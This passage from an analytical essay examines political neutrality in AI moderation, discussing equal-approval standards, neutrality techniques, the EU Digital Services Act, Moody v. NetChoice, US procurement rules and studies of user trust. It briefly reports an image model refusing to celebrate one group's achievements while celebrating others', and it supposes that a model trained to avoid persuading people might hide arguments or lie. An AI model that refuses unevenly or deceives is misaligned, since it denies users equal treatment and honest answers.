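Instead of looking for points on which the sides agree, a system can try to represent each side fairly. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for chatbot answers to controversial questions, which he calls maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Researchers could measure this with a survey. Suppose tenants and owners read three draft answers about rent control:

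| Draft | Tenants who approve | Owners who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 74% |

Draft A clearly fails. B meets the equal-approval condition exactly, but more people on both sides approve of C. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which favours C because at least 74 percent of each side approve of it. A developer would have to decide whether a small inequality matters more than the extra approval.

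Stray prefers this standard to one that requires a chatbot to have no effect on people's opinions. He cites an experiment in which conversations with several language models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A model trained to prevent such shifts might hide good arguments or even lie. Stray reasonably concludes that a shift in opinion is not enough to prove bias, because better arguments should persuade people.

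Maximum equal approval does not transfer directly to moderation, because an answer about rent control can include both sides' perspectives, but the landlord post must either stay up or come down. The forum could instead survey both sides about its policy or threshold. If 30 percent of tenants and 65 percent of owners would accept a threshold of 0.5, and 55 percent of each would accept 0.7, the forum would choose 0.7 under this standard. The managers would still have to decide who counts as a side. If they included a small group that rejects all moderation, that group would in effect have a veto, because no threshold would get much approval from it.

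*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* describes eight other ways to approximate neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible because even a moderate position is a position, and because the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility. Like Raz, they point out that doing nothing helps the stronger side. They add that nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or an answer's consequences, and that a model that is neutral on average may still favour one side in a particular answer. These last points show that neutrality is hard to verify or guarantee, not that it is impossible. They accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance. Their argument is therefore strongest against global neutrality and leaves room for more limited kinds.

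They designed the eight techniques mostly for chatbots that answer political questions, and some suit moderation much better than others:

| Technique | For a chatbot's answers | For judging posts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Poor fit, since declining to judge a post leaves it up |
| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering directly | Limited, for instance a warning label in place of deletion |
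| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Possible in an explanation or attached note, but not in the verdict |
| Output transparency | Label a biased answer as biased | Good fit: show the rule, the score and any split among the judges |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat users and comparable topics alike | Good fit, unless the rule depends on who is speaking |
| Reflective neutrality | Match each user's own outlook | Possible through personal filters |
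| System transparency | Publish the model's known biases | Good fit: publish error rates by group and language |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer many models with different biases | Possible if users can easily move to another forum |

Treating all authors the same can make judgements of reclaimed slurs less accurate. If the forum gives every author the same verdict on the same words, it will delete some friendly uses or keep some hostile ones. To take an author's identity into account, the forum has to collect or guess it, and it risks the bias that Kamruzzaman and Kim found.

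Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques chatbots were already using. They turned 150 political topics and statements into 3,000 prompts. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. They also asked about rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time, which they counted as unnecessary. Judging whether an answer is balanced therefore requires first deciding which questions are open to reasonable disagreement. The percentages are rough, since GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75 percent of a small sample.

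### Letting readers set their own filters

Personal filters are the closest thing in moderation to reflective neutrality. The forum lets each reader set their own threshold for how much hostility to see. The landlord post, which scored 0.74, would be hidden from a reader with a strict filter but visible to one with a lenient filter. Bluesky, a social network, goes further and lets users subscribe to independent labelling services, then choose whether to hide the labelled posts, cover them with a warning or show them. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that cheap models such as CoPE will similarly help small communities enforce their own standards.

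This approach suits disputes over taste and offence. A tenant who enjoys swearing and an owner who hates it can both use the forum without either setting the rule for the other. It also works for partisans who disagree about where to set the threshold, because they no longer have to share one.

The forum still makes important choices for its readers. Many people never change a default setting, so the managers' default will determine what much of the audience sees. If 70 percent of readers keep a default of 0.7, none of them will see the landlord post. Readers can also choose only among the available categories and scores. If the classifier scores friendly posts in African American English too high, everyone who sets a strict filter will miss some of those posts, and readers cannot correct the ranking by moving the slider. Fisher and colleagues add that matching each user's outlook may reinforce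 people's biases and reduce their contact with opposing views.

A more serious objection is that some posts harm people other than the reader. A tenant can protect herself by hiding medical misinformation, but the post telling people to take down their carbon monoxide alarms also endangers the children of readers who leave it visible. The landlord can hide the forum post that lists his address, but the people planning to visit him tonight can still read it.

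## What the law demands and what the public accepts

A personal filter can't protect the landlord whose address is on the forum, so somebody has to decide about that post for every reader. Legislators and courts have begun to set terms for such decisions, but the terms differ. European law requires platforms to apply their rules objectively, while American constitutional law protects a platform's freedom to favour some opinions over others. Since 2025 the United States government has also demanded "ideological neutrality", but only in the language models its own agencies buy.

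### Objectivity in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. In the text that the Council of the European Union printed, these provisions matter most for automated moderation:

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Apply and enforce restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights | All online intermediaries |
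| 15 | Publish yearly indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | All except small firms |
| 16 | Decide on reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" | Services that host content |
| 17 | Give the author reasons, including the rule relied on and any use of automation | Services that host content |
| 20 | Offer free complaints, and decide them under qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" | Online platforms except small firms |

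The Act defines 24 terms but not "objective". Article 14 gives the best clue to its meaning, because it requires a service to apply its restrictions objectively but lets the service choose most of them. The forum would meet this duty if it deleted the address post because a published rule forbids it, but not if it spared the post because the author bought advertising. Article 16 concerns illegal content, so the standard there is a statute, and the managers' opinion of it should make no difference.

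In practice, companies' own rules matter far more than the law. Stieffatre, in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, cites a European Commission figure that 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

Article 14 may require more than following those terms, because it also mentions fundamental rights. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* argues that users could in principle rely on these rights against a platform, provided that those interpreting Article 14 apply European and international human rights standards. A tenant could then object to a rule that bans the word "parasites" only when it refers to landlords, even if the forum enforced the rule without error.

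A Berlin court case from September 2025 concerned LinkedIn's removal of posts about Covid-19 that *EC denies Digital Services Act is behind LinkedIn censorship* (Brussels Signal, 2025) describes as accurate. The court repeatedly cited the Digital Services Act (DSA) to justify its ruling. The European Commission replied that LinkedIn had acted under its own terms, and that the DSA does not order the removal of specific content but requires openness about decisions and a right of appeal. On the Commission's account, a post's accuracy matters mainly if the platform's own rules take it into account.

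The duty to give reasons is more concrete. If the forum deletes "Landlords are parasites", Article 17 requires it to name the rule and explain why the post breaks it, so "our system scored this 0.74" would hardly be enough. Article 15 is of limited use because one overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Another article requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language. Those figures would show whether a classifier works badly in Maltese, but they wouldn't cover Arabic, which isn't an official EU language.

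Article 20 lets platforms fully automate the first decision. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) treats filters that can block posts before publication as a form of prior restraint, which raises particular concerns for free expression. Human supervision is required only when a user complains, and it could mean reading every complaint or checking a sample. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026. Spending one minute on each would take 2.75 million hours, or roughly 1,600 working years. Large companies could afford that, but a minute is not much time to judge whether someone used a slur in a friendly way.

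Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70 percent of them because it thought the platforms had failed to enforce their own policies. In such cases the centre checks how a platform applied its policy but doesn't change the policy.

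People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so the 70 percent is not an error rate for hate speech moderation in general. A reversal also doesn't always mean that an independent reader disagreed with the platform. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that over three quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 rulings went against platforms, some only because the platform never supplied the content.

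### Moody v. NetChoice and the model's own choice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing opinions that the platforms' staff disliked. In effect, the laws required platforms to be neutral between viewpoints. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court ruled on the challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024).

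The Court sent the cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Choosing what appears in a Facebook feed, for instance, may involve more editorial judgement than delivering private messages, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion strongly supported platforms. She concluded, in a passage quoted by the legal scholar Kosseff, that the First Amendment protects platforms to the extent that they "create expressive products".

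A newspaper has a right to choose which letters it prints because the choice expresses something, and *Moody* extends similar reasoning to curated feeds. A platform that tells users its software has no point of view therefore weakens its argument in court that its curation is protected expression. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, gives a narrower reading of the decision. EPIC agrees that a state cannot justify a law by its wish to balance the opinions people see online, but thinks other aims, such as competition or consumer choice, could still justify regulating platforms.

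Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what counts as hateful. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech Savvy Justice Barrett* contrasts this with an algorithm that only carries out human judgements. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch noted that even the builders of AI systems don't really understand the systems' decisions, and similarly asked whether such decisions are "equally expressive as the decisions made by humans".

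The forum could fall anywhere between Barrett's two cases. If its managers write a policy prompt that forbids comparing people to vermin but allows harsh words about occupations, they have made the main choice and the model applies it. If the prompt is only "remove hateful posts", the model's training supplies most of the standard. The audits found that different suppliers' models classify the same sentences very differently, so choosing a model could be like hiring an editor for her taste, but only if the managers knew how the model classified posts. Managers who picked the cheapest supplier without testing its model have expressed very little of their own view about landlords.

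Barrett's question does not bind any court, and some lawyers think she should not have asked it. A critic on The Volokh Conspiracy complains that she discusses issues the case did not present. Barthold, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls her opinion "oddly popular, wholly wrong". *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from his organisation, TechFreedom, argues that what language models write is expressive and therefore protected like other speech. That argument applies less clearly to moderation, where a model may output only "safe" or "unsafe" and the disputed act is the deletion. If courts take up Barrett's doubt, platforms that let a model set the standard may find it harder to resist state laws that require neutrality.

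### Ideological neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

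The order does not govern how platforms moderate content. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace, and the Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), excludes regulation of AI outside agencies. The order is still one of the few official attempts to define neutrality for a language model.

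The definition is sensible in two ways. It targets what developers intend, which they can control more easily than effects, and it lets a vendor with a viewpoint comply by publishing the instructions or specifications that contain its value judgements. But because it focuses on intent, it does not cover political stances that a model picks up by accident from its training text.

Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order describes an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups. Such uneven refusals fail almost any test of equal treatment. Trump said more bluntly that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

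There is also some evidence that language models lean left in general. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post test on about 29 sensitive subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, but never only a right-leaning view. The test covered answers to questions, not verdicts on posts, and someone had to judge which answers were left-leaning. Such a lopsided result would still worry an agency that serves voters of every party.

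The most serious criticism is that the order takes a side while defining neutrality. It calls DEI one of the most destructive ideologies and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is partly a factual question that researchers can test. A model that reported evidence of such treatment would follow the first principle but might look suspect under the second. OMB's guidance is more even-handed because it restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", but the order remains in force.

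An industry coalition warns that contractors who only supply somebody else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, made some concessions in its new contract clause, compulsory from 19 October 2026. The clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

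GSA nevertheless kept the right to run automated tests of a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend its use at any time. These tests need software that recognises ideology, so the agency faces the same choices as the forum. Suppose an official asks a model for a history of rent control and the answer mentions that some landlords refused Black tenants. One annotator might label that relevant history and another unsolicited ideology, and the test would reflect whichever label the agency preferred. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she supports testing for bias but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the shorter clause less open to political misuse than the earlier drafts, though not free of it.

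Other agencies have kept the original wording. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes compliance a condition of payment and suggests testing models with matched pairs of prompts. It separately defines bias as systematic unfairness in a system's outcomes, so contractors must satisfy one standard about developers' intentions and another about results. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and told them that compliance was mandatory. OMB's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

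### Do people think machines are more impartial?

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that people consider a machine fairer than a human moderator. One might expect them to, since a machine has no party membership and no grudge against the author of a post.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, told 676 people that AI, a human or both had classified posts involving hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They also varied whether the system flagged the post, and whether participants could see how it worked or give it feedback. People trusted AI about as much as humans. With about 225 people for each type of moderator, the study had a good chance of detecting an average difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one. People who believed machines are accurate and unbiased trusted AI more, while those who believed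 machines can't grasp nuance trusted it less. Being able to give feedback also raised trust.

A companion paper by Molina and Sundar found that conservatives and people who distrust other humans tend to trust AI moderators more. They may be comparing the software with human moderators they already suspect of bias. If so, their trust is better evidence of what they think of human moderators than of how good the software is.

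In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (2022), Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues had participants use a simulated social network for two days. The network attributed the moderation of harassing comments to AI, to other users or to nobody in particular. Participants trusted decisions attributed to AI less than those attributed to other users, especially when the comment was ambiguous, and saw less accountability in the system. They did not rate AI as more or less objective than other users, but may have trusted it less because it was unclear who would answer for its mistakes.

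In *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues used larger, representative samples totalling 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants considered algorithmic moderation *more* transparent than human moderation, especially when they received no explanation for a deletion. A link to the community guidelines made the outcome seem less fair.

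In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries. But whether they agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found it more than who had supposedly made it.

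All these experiments were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Participants were mostly judging the label "AI" and had little experience of software that can produce fluent explanations of its decisions. People who now use language models every day might respond differently.

### Seeming neutral and being neutral

Gonçalves and colleagues found that when participants received no explanation, they considered an algorithm more transparent than a person, even though they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. A system can therefore seem better than it is. A score of 0.74 can mislead in the same way, because it looks like a measurement.

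A tenant who counted deletions might just as easily make the opposite error, suspecting bias even if the software ignored who wrote each post and tenants broke the rules more often. Pan's result suggests that explaining the method would persuade only some tenants, since people who dislike a decision also tend to doubt the process behind it. Surveys of users therefore cannot show whether a moderation system is neutral, though they can show whether users will put up with it, which the forum also needs to know.

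### Reasons and appeals in place of neutrality

Judges also disagree about what counts as excessive force or a reasonable rent, and losing parties often still believe they were right. Legal systems expect them to comply anyway, partly because the judge heard both sides, gave reasons and could be overruled. The DSA applies this approach to platforms. A forum may be unable to prove that its definition of "hateful" is neutral, but it can tell the author which rule her post broke, let her respond and have someone else review the decision.

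This makes deletions easier to accept, and it also corrects decisions that platforms themselves come to regard as mistakes. According to Pingen, platforms reversed about 30 percent of the decisions that users contested, nearly 50 million in all. People who report a post can also complain when it stays up, so the procedure covers both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up.

Appeals are less useful against bias, because each one concerns a single post. A tenant who appeals cannot see that the software wrongly flags tenants twice as often as owners. Appeals can even widen a gap. Suppose instead that the forum wrongly deletes 100 posts by each group, 60 owners and 20 tenants appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The owners are left with 40 wrongful deletions and the tenants with 80, although the software treated them alike and the reviewers made no mistakes. Only checking a random sample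 of decisions, including those nobody contested, would reveal the software's bias or the full extent of the gap that appeals create.

The reasons given must also be the real ones. Giving reasons is meant to expose errors, but quoting a rule that had little influence on the model's verdict can help hide an error if it leads the author to give up her appeal.

An appeal is also of little use if the platform can ignore the result. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues see early signs of due process in Europe's dispute bodies, but say these bodies are constrained by how far platforms take part and share information. (Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies.) Appeals Centre Europe says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in most of its cases about suspended accounts. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the centre knows of only a "handful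 of cases" in which a platform complied with its rulings to remove harmful content.
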